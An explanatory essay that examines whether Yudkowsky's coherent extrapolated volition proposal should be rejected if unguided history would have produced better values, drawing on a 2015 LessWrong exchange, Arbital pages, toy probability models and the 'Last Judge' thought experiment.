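# If ordinary history would have done better, should coherent extrapolated volition be rejected?

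## What CEV is and how it came to be compared with history

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a machine far more capable than humanity should do with its power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, put it forward in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on that, rather than carry out people's requests as they stand or follow its programmers' idea of the good. Working out what people would want in this way is called extrapolation, and it starts from the minds people have now.

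In February 2015 Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed testing CEV by imagining that someone had run it on the people of some past age. If their values would have developed better without it, Goetz wrote, then CEV is worse than doing nothing. Whether that test is fair, and what follows if CEV fails it, depends on details that the short definition leaves out.

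### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

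So far this is common sense, and nobody would bother to call it extrapolation. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a remote island who must decide how to write the code of a benevolent AI. Fred would have to learn whole disciplines rather than one missing fact, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. That would take years, and versions of Fred shaped by different chance events in those years would write different AIs. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise any of them. Still, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. For example, although he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

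The islander is useful for the comparison with history because anyone from a distant age would be in his position, far from the answer and able to develop in several directions. Yudkowsky describes the difficulty with three terms. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, *spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes, and *muddle* is how far the person contradicts himself. Yudkowsky calls all three ad hoc and expects better concepts to replace them.

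### The clauses of the definition

Each phrase in the definition of CEV corrects a different fault in people's present wishes. "Knew more" corrects ignorance, as in the diamond example. "Thought faster" corrects poor reasoning. For example, a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought.

The clause about being more the people they wish to be goes further, because it lets the AI give some of a person's motives priority over others. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky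 leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and the justification is Fred's own wish about what sort of man to be.

People also change one another's minds, so an extrapolation that modelled each person alone would get them wrong. This is why the definition of CEV includes the words about growing up further together. The machine has to estimate how people would argue, persuade and influence one another, and this is where extrapolation looks most like a simulated history. But Yudkowsky says CEV may leave out social forces that aren't worth extrapolating, and his example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

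"Coherent" refers to the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. LessWrong's index page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives Yudkowsky's explanation that the machine should act only on those parts, and elsewhere keep good options open and let people decide. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In the 2004 paper, a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity may lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require more agreement before steering humanity into one particular future than before steering it away from one, but by the end of the paper he had made these rules optional.

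The last two phrases of the definition apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. Their wishes are to be extrapolated as they wish that extrapolated, and interpreted as they wish that interpreted. If Fred would not want a certain craving to count towards his volition, it does not count. And if humanity's extrapolated volition were to use a different procedure altogether, the machine should adopt that procedure.

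This is why Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure that the AI runs. The programmers do not have to get it exactly right. It only has to be good enough to work out what code humanity would want to run, which might be an improved way of extrapolating, a legislature, a constitution, or something else entirely. If people would rather not have their extrapolated volition carried out, the AI replaces itself or shuts down in an orderly way. If the extrapolation is too chaotic to give an answer, the AI must stop rather than guess. Even if the extrapolation succeeds, Yudkowsky supposes that people would want the AI to give what he calls emergency first aid, perhaps set a few background rules of life, and leave the rest of the future to them.

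CEV has no fixed output to compare with history. If it were run on the people of some early century, it might reorganise their world completely, or cure their diseases and withdraw. It might also find that they wanted no such machine and switch itself off, in which case history would go on much as if nobody had built it.

### Minds, not trends

The paper closes with a list of questions and answers, and the first question concerns the relation between CEV and history. Christian Rovner asked how one extrapolates what people would think, and whether the AI treats the volitions of present and past humans as a data set and looks for trends that it can extend.

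Yudkowsky answered that he instead had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The result should approximate what would happen if one made certain improvements to a person's mind. For example, one might add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, or see what opinions he held after growing up for another fifty years. Many of the details might average out across a whole population, in which case the machine could use coarser models to approximate the same result.

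Extending a historical trend is very different from carrying out CEV. A historical trend results from everything that influenced people, including conquest, trade, disease, migration and differences in birth rates as well as argument. An AI that extended the trend would extend the effects of all of these together. CEV keeps the changes that come from learning, reflection, self-command and the kinds of mutual influence that people would endorse, so its results may differ greatly from history's. CEV might reach in a day the values that history took a thousand years to reach, or it might never reach them, if history produced them in a way that no amount of reflection could.

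Yudkowsky does appeal to history, but as a reason to expect that present values need correcting, not as the rule for correcting them. He writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years and that people alive today may look like barbarians to their descendants. He therefore wants the machine to look far enough ahead to find the moment when people realise that some ordinary practice of theirs is a crime.

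He is still open to challenge, because his confidence in moral growth depends on a particular reading of the past. *Value evolution*, an earlier LessWrong post, identifies that reading as the source of CEV's appeal. On this reading, morality has been improving, and the cause is that people became more intelligent and came closer to *reflective equilibrium*, where someone's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict. *Value evolution* treats these as separate claims that each need support. The rival reading is that the past shows *moral drift*, a change in values that is not an improvement by any standard independent of the change itself. Someone who accepts the drift reading has no reason to regret it if CEV departs from history, but someone who thinks history has been doing well for reasons other than reflection has good reason to worry.

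Yudkowsky returned to the matter in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopaedia article, where he considers a shortcut in which the AI predicts what civilisation will think in a thousand years and acts on that. He objects that the AI's presence would alter those thousand years, and that if the AI stood aside, people might wreck their own minds, for instance by accidentally putting themselves into permanent bliss while modifying their brains. Later changes are not necessarily improvements, so the target needs an abstract description of which changes count, such as those that follow from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. Yudkowsky therefore rejects unguided history as an AI's target, but this does not settle whether it can serve as a standard for judging CEV.

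The same article limits CEV to builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI, meaning make it pursue the goal they intend, even a very complicated one. The first such AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and the members of a project might agree in advance to try CEV with their second. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that unenhanced humans probably should not try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

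### The exchange of February 2015

The comparison with past ages came up in a weekly reading group on LessWrong, led by Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI. The group was discussing *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and reached the part on CEV on 17 February 2015. Grace asked, among other things, what research people would pursue in this area.

Diego Caleiro answered by asking which era's people should have their volition extrapolated. He thought it unlikely that every era would give the same result, since that would mean history has a single final destination. Goetz concluded that if CEV does not give the same result for people from any period, then either it does not work or human values are not coherent enough to make it worth attempting. Caleiro replied that perhaps most of the result is the same whatever the era, while some part, say between 2 and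 20 per cent, depends on historical circumstance.

Another participant suggested running an implementation of CEV on the values of a past age, stopping it before it finished, and checking whether it was approaching modern values. This experiment treats nearness to modern values as success, but whether modern values deserve that role is part of the dispute.

Sebastian Hagen objected to Goetz's demand. He described a possible world in which each age adds, largely by chance, moral claims that all later ages keep. CEV would work perfectly well there if run on people today, even though running it on an early age would have had consequences that people today would find very bad. So different results from different eras would not show that the procedure is broken. Goetz replied that he did not see why such accumulated claims should be good, and then stated the test. If the natural development from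 the earlier period did better than CEV from that period would have done, he wrote, CEV is "worse than doing nothing at all". Hagen explained his model further and repeated that anyone using CEV in such a world would aim it at their own contemporaries, but he did not address the comparison with doing nothing. The exchange was over by 21 February.

The *history test* comes entirely from that one sentence in a forum comment, and no literature has developed under its name. LessWrong's index page lists dozens of posts about CEV, from 2008 to April 2026, and none has the test in its title. Goetz gave no historical example. His sentence begins with "if", and he left open whether history ever did better.

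### Two steps

A reader might draw two separate conclusions from Goetz's remark. The first is that CEV would have been worse than doing nothing. The second is that people should therefore give up the approach.

The comparison needs some notation. Let *t* be the *seeding date*, the date at which the people whose volition the machine extrapolates are alive. Let C(*t*) be the outcome if somebody runs CEV on those people, and let H(*t*) be *unguided history* from the same date: the course that values and events take if no machine carries out an extrapolated volition. Let S be a *standard of judgement*, a set of values by which one outcome is better than another, and write S(x) for the value of an outcome x by that standard. Step 1 then claims, for some particular *t* and S, that

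S(C(*t*)) < S(H(*t*)).

Put this way, Goetz's sentence is nearly true by definition. If the inequality holds, CEV did worse than doing nothing would have, at that date and by that standard. The difficulty is in showing that it holds in any particular case, which first requires definite values for *t*, S and H. Nobody has ever observed C(*t*), so every use of the test must also rest on a guess about what CEV would have done.

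Goetz's sentence does not settle whether CEV must lose at every past date or at only one, but the date is the least of the difficulties. In Yudkowsky's account on Arbital, the date is not a free choice, because the machine extrapolates the people alive when it runs. It leaves out the dead mainly because the living are the simplest group for everyone to agree on, and if the living would want the dead included, their extrapolated volition can include them. Nobody proposes to run CEV on the eighteenth century, and imagining it seeded at a past date is a way to judge the method from outside.

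The choice of S matters far more. Someone in the reading group pointed out that if one society moved from values A to values B, and another from B to A, both would believe they had made moral progress. So if S is the morality that history arrived at, history starts with an enormous advantage. But if S is what the people of date *t* would themselves want on full reflection, CEV is very unlikely to lose, because that is what it aims at. It could lose only through a botched extrapolation or a failure to agree. We can learn something about CEV from the comparison only when S has some support independent of both history and CEV.

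H(*t*) is also ambiguous. It may mean *realised history*, the course that events took, or *expected history*, the average over all the courses that events could have taken from *t*, weighted by probability. A critic looking back knows the realised course, but a person deciding at *t* whether to start the machine could not have known it and would have had to compare the expected value of S(C(*t*)) with the expected value of S(H(*t*)). Judging by realised history and judging by expected history can lead to opposite verdicts on the same date if history happened to go unusually well or badly.

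One must also say whether S applies to the endpoint or the whole course of a history. Two histories may end with the same laws and moral opinions, even if one includes an extra century of war. Goetz wrote of development doing "better", which suits a judgment of the values at the end of a process, but for the people who lived through that century, the course matters at least as much as the endpoint.

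Finally, "doing nothing" can mean two things, and Yudkowsky uses both as baselines in the 2004 paper. He says that until the machine is irrevocably in motion, its makers can always refuse to go on, and humanity will then be "no worse off than before". Here doing nothing means that life continues. He also says that careless builders elsewhere are on course to destroy everybody with an AI of their own, in which case doing nothing means that somebody else's AI determines the outcome. For a seeding date in antiquity the two baselines are the same, because nobody else was about to build an AI. This is one reason why a verdict about antiquity does not carry over easily to the present.

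Rejecting CEV because it would have failed in the past means applying that verdict to the present, which Goetz's earlier demand would justify. If a sound method must give the same result for every era, one bad result is enough to reject it for all of them, because either the other results are equally bad or they differ and the method is unsound. Without that demand, a past failure is only evidence about the present, and its strength depends on how similar the two situations are. Hagen's objection is therefore to the rejection of CEV. He could grant that CEV would have served an early age worse than its own history did and still recommend it for people now.

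The case for rejecting CEV also depends on the alternative. Yudkowsky already advises against attempting CEV as a first project, so the history test would change plans only if it showed that builders who had mastered alignment and dealt with the immediate danger should still aim at something else or leave the future to take its course.

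## An ancient city that builds the machine

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines an ancient Greek city that owns a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than all of humanity, and whose citizens must tell it what to do. The page guesses that the Greeks would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. The machine would have kept promoting such deaths long after the Greeks' descendants had stopped admiring them. One might conclude that people today are no better placed, since whatever seems a good idea to them may look just as regrettable in a million years.

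Arbital replies by asking what the Greeks should have done instead. They could not have written down modern values, because they did not have them. Nor could they have told the machine to do what is right, because "right" is only a word, and a machine needs a question it can compute. But if they had been clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds, and that they themselves might be wrong about some things, they could have asked the machine what they would want if they knew more facts, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's example of such a change is a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A Greek who longed to die in battle might likewise have kept his admiration for courage and lost his enthusiasm for dying, or he might have kept both.

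### Fixing values and extrapolating them

If the Greeks build their current values into the machine, every mistake in those values becomes permanent, including mistakes they would have admitted a week later. This is *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change the values or institutions anymore. If they instead have the machine extrapolate those values, it can correct any mistake they would have come to recognize.

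Fixing the machine's values is a poor choice even for people whose values are mostly sound, so the Greeks' trouble was not simply that they had the wrong values. Arbital points out that a modern builder who told the machine to promote liberal democracy would probably want to adjust his definition of liberal democratic values a little after further discussion. He can predict this about himself, so why would he want his first attempt to bind everyone a million years later?

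CEV would also have included more people than the citizens had in mind. It extrapolates the volition of every human alive when it runs, so the machine would have had to count the city's slaves, its women, and the Persians whom the citizens hoped to die gloriously fighting. The wish for glorious battle would have had to survive the opposition of the people the citizens wanted to fight.

In 2004, Yudkowsky added a safeguard that matters for people as far from the end of their own reflection as the Greeks were. An extrapolated self should have less power to order something done the further it is from the present person, but its power to forbid should shrink much more slowly. He imagines distant future selves who are 80 per cent likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason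 to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. The Greeks' distant selves could therefore have stopped the machine from installing a cult of heroic death, but could not have imposed an incomprehensible modern or post-modern programme in its place.

So the Greeks should prefer extrapolating their values to fixing them in place. But Arbital's question was what they should have done if they *had* to program an AI, which rules out building no machine, as actually happened. Extrapolation could be far better than fixing their values and still be worse than leaving history alone. Goetz's test compares extrapolation with ordinary history, and applying it to the Greeks requires guessing what CEV would have extrapolated from Greek minds.

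### Would the Greeks have arrived where we would?

LessWrong contributors argued about this in 2013. One held that the whole point of CEV is to extrapolate well enough that later people would not hate the result of running it on an earlier group. He guessed that the result would depend mostly on the extrapolation process and little on the starting group, so CEV run on ancient Greece would match CEV run on modern humanity. His opponent thought that modern Westerners would probably hate the CEV of Europeans alive in 1300, and asked what evidence there was that such a convenient extrapolation is possible. The first contributor replied that his reasons would fill a whole post, so his claim in this exchange is little more than a guess.

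Another participant tried to help him by pointing out that CEV includes how people would have grown up together. Technology and social life took people from Greek values to modern ones, so a machine that modelled those forces might follow the same course. But this works only if history had just one course to follow, which the same participant thought very unlikely, and it could also bring in the nastier social forces.

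A better argument for convergence starts from human psychology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, expects the values of neurologically intact humans to overlap a good deal because they share the same basic mental equipment, including a taste for symmetry and simplicity in moral argument. If three people find a pie and argue over how to divide it, all of them will think of giving each person a third. He was writing about disagreements between living people, but the argument applies equally well to the Greeks, who had the same equipment. He leaves open how far it goes, writing that two people who disagree now might or might not be much closer after learning every relevant fact and thinking for a million years.

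Commenters on *The Meaning of Right* pressed the second possibility. One supposed that human morality has two stable end-points. People at one want the typical person to have as many years of healthy life as possible, while people at the other want their own group to be as far ahead of everyone else as possible. The commenter thought that most civilised societies had in practice lived by the morality of group advantage, and that the wider concern might seem natural only to people brought up with it. Someone replied that these societies wanted their own people to do well and merely used the misery of outsiders as a flattering comparison, and added that a mind which knew the life story of every person on earth would care about them all, much as people now care about their friends.

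If knowing an enslaved foreigner's whole life would make a Greek citizen care about him, then "knew more" might be enough to move the citizen a long way towards modern values. If knowledge can leave his loyalties unchanged, the values of the two eras may never converge, however much people in both learn.

The opposing view is that the result depends on the order in which people learn and argue. In 2008 a LessWrong commenter called Marcello objected that a person's mood on first hearing an argument could affect which arguments he came to trust, and that such small differences might grow until two extrapolations of the same person had little in common. Yudkowsky answered with his rule that the machine acts only where the extrapolations agree. That rule makes divergence less dangerous, but it leaves open how much the extrapolations would agree.

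The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) develops the worry at length in *On the limits of idealized values*. He criticises the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Even if the idealised person eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every relevant experience, he might end up with very different values depending on the order in which he does so. The order of experiences often shapes people's values in ordinary life too. For example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so he moves there with her, reads Seneca and begins to spend his time with libertarians.

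Letting people choose the right order for themselves may not avoid this. Carlsmith imagines Bob setting up a "moral parliament", an assembly in which representatives of his competing moral views debate and vote. The parliament he designs may depend on the weather, his breakfast or which books he happened to read first, and so may his judgment about which possible parliament best represents him. CEV faces the same difficulty. It is defined to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they wish them to be extrapolated, but their wishes about extrapolation may be as unsettled as their other wishes.

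These arguments show that the result could depend on order, but not how much, and neither side has run an extrapolation. Carlsmith allows that the procedures may all eventually converge. He adds that partial agreement could be enough for many purposes, since hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats.

Convergence also raises a problem, at least if it comes about the way the 2013 contributor supposed. Carlsmith asks what a dog would value if someone turned it into a being with full information, and whether its owner should consult that being before having the dog put down. Almost everything in the new mind would have come from the enlargement, so it's hard to see why its opinion should count as the dog's. A Greek could object to CEV on the same grounds. If the process supplies nearly all the content, CEV will give the same answer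 for his era as for ours, but he may wonder in what sense the answer is his.

### Hagen's world of permanent accidents

In his reply to Goetz, Hagen assumes that the starting date matters but denies that this is a fault. He imagines a world in which morality is completely undefined at time 0. At time 1 people permanently decide that death is bad, at time 2 they permanently decide that pleasure is good, and so on. He calls the moral claims that accumulate this way *invariants*, because every later morality also includes them.

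If somebody runs CEV at time 1, the people whose volition the machine extrapolates are sure that death is bad but have no view about pleasure. Nothing in their minds points towards the decision that people will make at time 2, so no amount of extrapolation could find it. The machine might create a world in which nobody dies and nobody enjoys anything. Because the claims are permanent, everyone from time 2 onwards would judge this a dreadful outcome.

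Yet someone at time 2 could run CEV on his contemporaries with perfect confidence. The machine would protect them from death and give them pleasure, the only things anyone has decided to want so far. Hagen's people want to keep every past accident that produced their morality, but they may not particularly care how the remaining choices turn out, because they have no values yet that favour one result over another.

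The example is deliberately much simpler than real moral history. People reopen questions their ancestors thought closed, and reflection could surely make progress on some of the open ones. But Hagen only needed a world in which CEV gives different results for different eras and still does exactly what its users want. Goetz had claimed that such differences mean either that CEV doesn't work or that human values are too incoherent, and in Hagen's world neither is true.

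Goetz had said he did not see why the invariants should be good. Hagen answered only by defining them as claims that all later moralities keep, but a morality can be permanent without being an improvement. If the invariants are not good in any further sense, the Greeks' failure to find them is a loss only by the standard of people who already hold them. If they are good in some further sense, history in this world leads to good things that extrapolation misses, and CEV has a more serious problem than Hagen admitted.

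### Ten questions

Suppose morality consists of ten yes-or-no questions. Each century, a fair coin toss permanently settles one of them. A judge in century 6 gives an outcome one point for each of the six settled questions on which it agrees with the morality of his time. He gives no points for the other four because he has no opinion about them.

Realised history scores 6. It could not have scored anything else, since the judge took his answers from it.

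Now suppose someone had run CEV in century 2. People then had firm answers to two questions, which the machine keeps. Their minds contain nothing that favours yes or no on the rest, so on each of those the machine has an even chance of matching the answer that history later reached. Its expected score is

2 + 4 × ½ = 4.

By the judge's standard, CEV has lost, 4 to 6, and Goetz's inequality holds. But history would be expected to do no better than CEV if it ran again from century 2 without the machine. With the first two answers kept and a new coin toss for each of the four later questions, its expected score is also 2 + 4 × ½ = 4. The chance that this second history would match the first on all four questions is only 1 in 16.

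The judge has compared the machine with the one history that produced him. For a person in century 2 deciding whether to switch it on, the machine and ordinary history would both have had an expected value of 4. The judge can reasonably be glad that nobody switched it on, but he can't reasonably say that doing so would have been a mistake.

A machine that followed Yudkowsky's paper would not toss the coins, because it would leave unpredictable questions open. In this model, the century-2 machine would carry out the two settled answers and let people decide the other questions in their own time. The result is again a fresh history with an expected score of 4.

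If someone runs CEV in century 6 instead, the machine keeps all six answers and scores 6, the same as realised history. The judge's complaint against the early machine is therefore no reason for him to fear one built in his own day.

A judge from century 10, when history has settled everything, would see the matter differently:

| Outcome | Score from the judge in century 6 | Score from the judge in century 10 |
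|---|---:|---:|
| Realised history | 6 | 10 |
| CEV run in century 2 (expected) | 4 | 6 |
| History rerun from century 2 (expected) | 4 | 6 |
| CEV run in century 6 (expected) | 6 | 8 |
| History rerun from century 6 (expected) | 6 | 8 |

The later judge gives the century-6 machine 8 points and his own history 10, so he is glad that nobody built it. People in century 6 can foresee his verdict, whichever way the coins fall. It should not trouble them much, because if they build the machine, the people who live afterwards will be just as attached to the answers it left them. Each judge gives 10 points to the history that produced him, and whose values should be used to judge is a separate problem.

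The century-2 machine does better in the model if only part of morality depends on accident. If that part is 20 per cent, the top of Caleiro's range, and history and extrapolation always reach the same answer on the other 80 per cent of questions, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of matching history on each of the four questions. Its expected score then rises from 4 to 5.6. At 2 per cent, the bottom of his range, it is 5.96. If Caleiro was right, even a machine built in antiquity would have come fairly close to the morality of the judge's day.

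Actual history can also mislead us because catastrophes that could easily have happened did not. The model leaves this out, since its coin tosses settle only moral questions, and luck therefore affects which values people end up with but not whether they survive.

### If the questions have right answers

Suppose instead that the ten questions have right answers, which don't depend on what people in any century believe, and that the judge counts right answers rather than agreement with his own time. Suppose also that history leads to the right answer to each question with probability 0.7, and extrapolation with probability 0.6.

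The critic can again compare history with CEV from century 2 to century 6, this time using averages. The first two answers are the same in both outcomes, so they cancel out. On the four open questions, history gets 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 right on average, and CEV gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. This difference isn't due to one lucky run, because history would still be expected to get 2.8 right if events began again from century 2.

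The result also holds for the present. In century 6 there are four questions left, and if the two probabilities haven't changed, a machine built then will again get 2.4 right on average, where history would have got 2.8. Hagen's advice to run CEV only on one's own contemporaries doesn't help, because the machine's disadvantage no longer comes from having started too early. In general, if history is right with probability *h*, extrapolation is right with probability *e*, and there are *n* open questions, the expected loss from running CEV is *n*(*h* − *e*). The seeding date affects the size of the loss by changing *n*, but whether CEV does worse than history depends only on *h* and *e*.

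The figures 0.7 and 0.6 are invented and could just as easily be swapped. It is not obvious why history should be more reliable. The conquests, famines and epidemics that change people's values don't particularly tend to lead them to right answers. But people in real history live with the consequences of their answers and hear from those who suffer from them. An extrapolation ought to include this knowledge, since it is meant to work out what people would want if they knew more. Yet a person may know that a practice is cruel and still not change his mind until somebody makes him stop. If people often reach right answers that way, history could have an advantage over extrapolation that extra knowledge and thought would not remove. We can find out whether it does only by looking in detail at how values have actually improved.

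A single case would be weak evidence about whether history or CEV is more reliable, even if we could observe what CEV would have done. With the probabilities above, and treating the four questions as independent, history gets more of them right than CEV about 47 per cent of the time. They tie about 28 per cent of the time, and CEV does better in the remaining 25 per cent. If the probabilities were swapped, so that CEV was more reliable, history would still do better about 25 per cent of the time. If these are the only two possibilities, seeing history do better once should therefore only about double the odds that history is more reliable.

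The loss also depends on how extrapolation goes wrong. If people's extrapolated selves all agree but are mistaken about two questions in five, the machine will act on the mistakes and the full loss will follow. But the figure of 0.6 might instead mean that on every question about 60 per cent of people's extrapolated selves reach the right answer and 40 per cent firmly reject it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a disagreement that large should stop the machine from acting. People would then settle the question themselves, with history's 0.7 probability of getting it right, provided that the machine's presence did not make them worse at it. CEV would do as well as ordinary history on those questions, and it could still help wherever people agreed.

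The machine can also answer all four questions at once, while history takes four centuries. If each right answer scores one point for every century people live under it, and an open question scores nothing, then from century 3 to century 6 the machine scores 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 points and history scores 0.7 + 1.4 + 2.1 + 2.8 = 7. History ends with better values, but the people who lived in those centuries would have done better with the machine. At 0.4 of a point per century, history needs another six and a half centuries to catch up. This result depends on treating an open question as worthless. If people who haven't settled a question act rightly half the time anyway, history scores 10 points over the same period and is already ahead.

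Step 1, as a claim about where values end up, then depends on whether history tracks what is better more reliably than reflection does. If both get there only by chance, the old machine does worse than the history that happened to occur, but not worse than history would on average. If history is more reliable, and if reflection fails by leading people to agree on wrong answers, Goetz is right about the past and very likely about the present as well.

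### Too incoherent to be worth trying

Goetz's other argument is that different results imply incoherent values. It doesn't depend on history having done better at anything. Hagen showed that the conclusion doesn't follow in some possible worlds, but one can make a stronger case for it in our world than Goetz did.

Ancient Greeks and modern people have the same kind of brain. If their extrapolated volitions still differ after both have learned all the facts and heard all the arguments, the difference must come from their earlier experiences. But people alive today have also had very different experiences, and even one person's experiences would differ depending on the order in which a machine presented the facts and arguments. If two thousand years of different experience permanently change where reflection ends, a different childhood may too, and perhaps even a different week. The starting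 date would then be only the most visible of many accidents that affect the result. The extrapolated wishes of living people would vary widely, and CEV would have very little to act on.

In the theory that Arbital sets out alongside CEV, a person who calls something right is referring to what extrapolating his own mind, as it is at that moment, would yield. If Greek and modern extrapolations never converge, then a Greek and a modern person who argue about what is right mean different things by the word, and neither need be mistaken. It's hard to see why anyone should give a machine control of the world to carry out a volition that would have been different if he had read his books in another order.

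Defenders of CEV have two answers. The first is that a value is no less binding on a person because he came to hold it by accident. Arbital's example is a pill that makes people want to kill. Taking the pill wouldn't make killing right, because by "right" the person means what his present values pick out, not whatever he might come to want. By the same reasoning, a modern person who opposes cruelty can admit that a Greek upbringing would have made him more tolerant of it and still oppose it just as firmly.

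The other answer is that CEV doesn't need a unique result to be worth having. In the discussion of Marcello's objection, one LessWrong contributor imagined many slightly different ways of carrying out the procedure, such as having a thousand copies of one thoughtful man live together comfortably until a large majority agreed on a plan. He expected these versions to lead to quite different futures, but said he would be pleased to have one of them picked at random, since a procedure with many possible results can be much better than a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

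That is persuasive if the only alternative is a paperclip maximizer. But Goetz was comparing CEV with doing nothing, so it matters how good people's shared wishes are and how many of them there are. Perhaps every era's extrapolated volition would agree on curing painful diseases and preventing the murder of everyone. A machine that did only this would be very valuable, but a machine given a short list of such tasks might provide the same benefits without modeling every human mind. If people share so few wishes, Goetz could fairly say that CEV is not worth the trouble.

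Some incoherence would affect CEV whatever era it started from. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a possible example in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Most people would reject a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes supplying constant pleasure, because nobody would have anything to strive for. But a future with something to strive for must be missing something. If that thing is worth striving for, a future that has it would be better still, and the same reasoning applies to that future. Repeating this reasoning may lead back to the future with the electrodes. Häggström was unsure how serious the problem is, and he noted that it would threaten any attempt to plan humanity's long-term future, with or without a superintelligence.

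A builder with a working extrapolation could in principle check for the incoherence that Goetz inferred from differences between eras. The builder could run the extrapolation many times on the same living people, changing the order of the facts and arguments, and see how much the results vary. In Hagen's world, the runs would agree on everything people had already settled and differ only on questions nobody yet cared about. A difference between the Greek and modern results would then be no reason to distrust the modern one. But if runs on the same people differed from one another as much as the Greek result differs from the modern one, Goetz would be right, and the builder would have learned this without needing to know anything about the Greeks.

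## An American of 1800 shown the year 2000

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers whether the makers of a CEV machine should check the outcome it predicts before they let it act. They might appoint a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He then asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but other white Americans might be horrified that the federal government had forced the change on every state. Yudkowsky thinks that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages. They would also see *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV, which might shock them further.

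An American of 1800 serving as Last Judge would probably have rejected the year 2000. Most people today would call that a mistake, but they would be judging by values he did not share. Goetz's test has the same problem, because he asks whether history did better without saying by whose values. The answer depends on whether one judges by the American's opinions as they stand, by what he would think after long reflection, by the values of people today, or by a standard independent of anyone's opinion.

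### The American before and after reflection

An American of 1800 shown the year 2000 would think history had gone badly. His reaction gives little support to CEV, because a machine that extrapolated the volition of everyone alive in 1800 would probably also have led to things that shocked him. He would be happiest with a machine that locked in his present values permanently, which would be as poor a choice for him as for the ancient Greeks.

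His horror is also only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky says that something about the distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good things get, and a bad future would horrify us too. Suppose a Last Judge would be horrified by 95 per cent of good futures and 99 per cent of bad ones, and initially thinks the two are equally likely. If he is horrified by what he sees, the probability that the future is good falls only from 50 per cent to about 49.

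It also matters which American we ask. Yudkowsky's viewers are white, and an enslaved American would presumably have felt very differently about the year 2000, but CEV would extrapolate both.

It is unclear how many of his objections the white American would drop if he were better informed. Commenters on *Value evolution*, Goetz's earlier LessWrong post on moral progress, debated a similar case. One supposed that a modern person sent to ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, while a Roman brought here would merely be surprised that we manage without them and would want to know how we feed people without slaves. If Romans accepted slavery only because they saw no other way to live, they would give it up once they learned of one. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that many people today think criminals deserve suffering for its own sake and would be appalled by a future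 that treated offenders with generosity and affection, even if crime stayed low.

Some of the American's objections probably rest on beliefs about what an economy needs or what people of other races are capable of. He would drop those objections if he learned the beliefs were false. But he may simply dislike interracial marriage, in which case learning more facts might not change his mind.

Suppose we ask him to choose only after he has learned all the facts and thought for as long as he likes. He is then very unlikely to prefer ordinary history to CEV, because CEV aims at roughly what he would value after such reflection. He might still prefer history if most other people's extrapolated wishes went against his own, and the two outcomes would be much the same if everyone wanted the machine to do nothing. Apart from these cases, choosing his reflective self as the judge decides the comparison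 in CEV's favour in advance.

### Judging by the values of today

People who think history has done well since 1800 usually mean that it has done well by today's values. Goetz raised the objection to this in the same discussion in which he proposed his test. He remarked that if one society moved from values A to B and another from B to A, each would think it had made moral progress.

If somebody could have run CEV on each society at the start, the citizens who end up with B would judge the outcomes by B. Their own history fits B perfectly, so CEV could at best have tied. The citizens who end up with A would reason the same way about A. History therefore wins or ties in both societies, whatever CEV would have done, although the societies moved in opposite directions and cannot both have improved. Such a comparison provides no evidence about CEV, so Goetz's remark undercuts his own test whenever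 the judge uses the values he acquired through his society's history.

Even if Goetz never meant to claim that history did better, his test is a problem for anyone who both believes in moral progress and supports CEV. Yudkowsky does both, so by his own values he approves of much that happened after 1800. He therefore can't call it prejudice to worry that CEV run in 1800 might have missed that progress.

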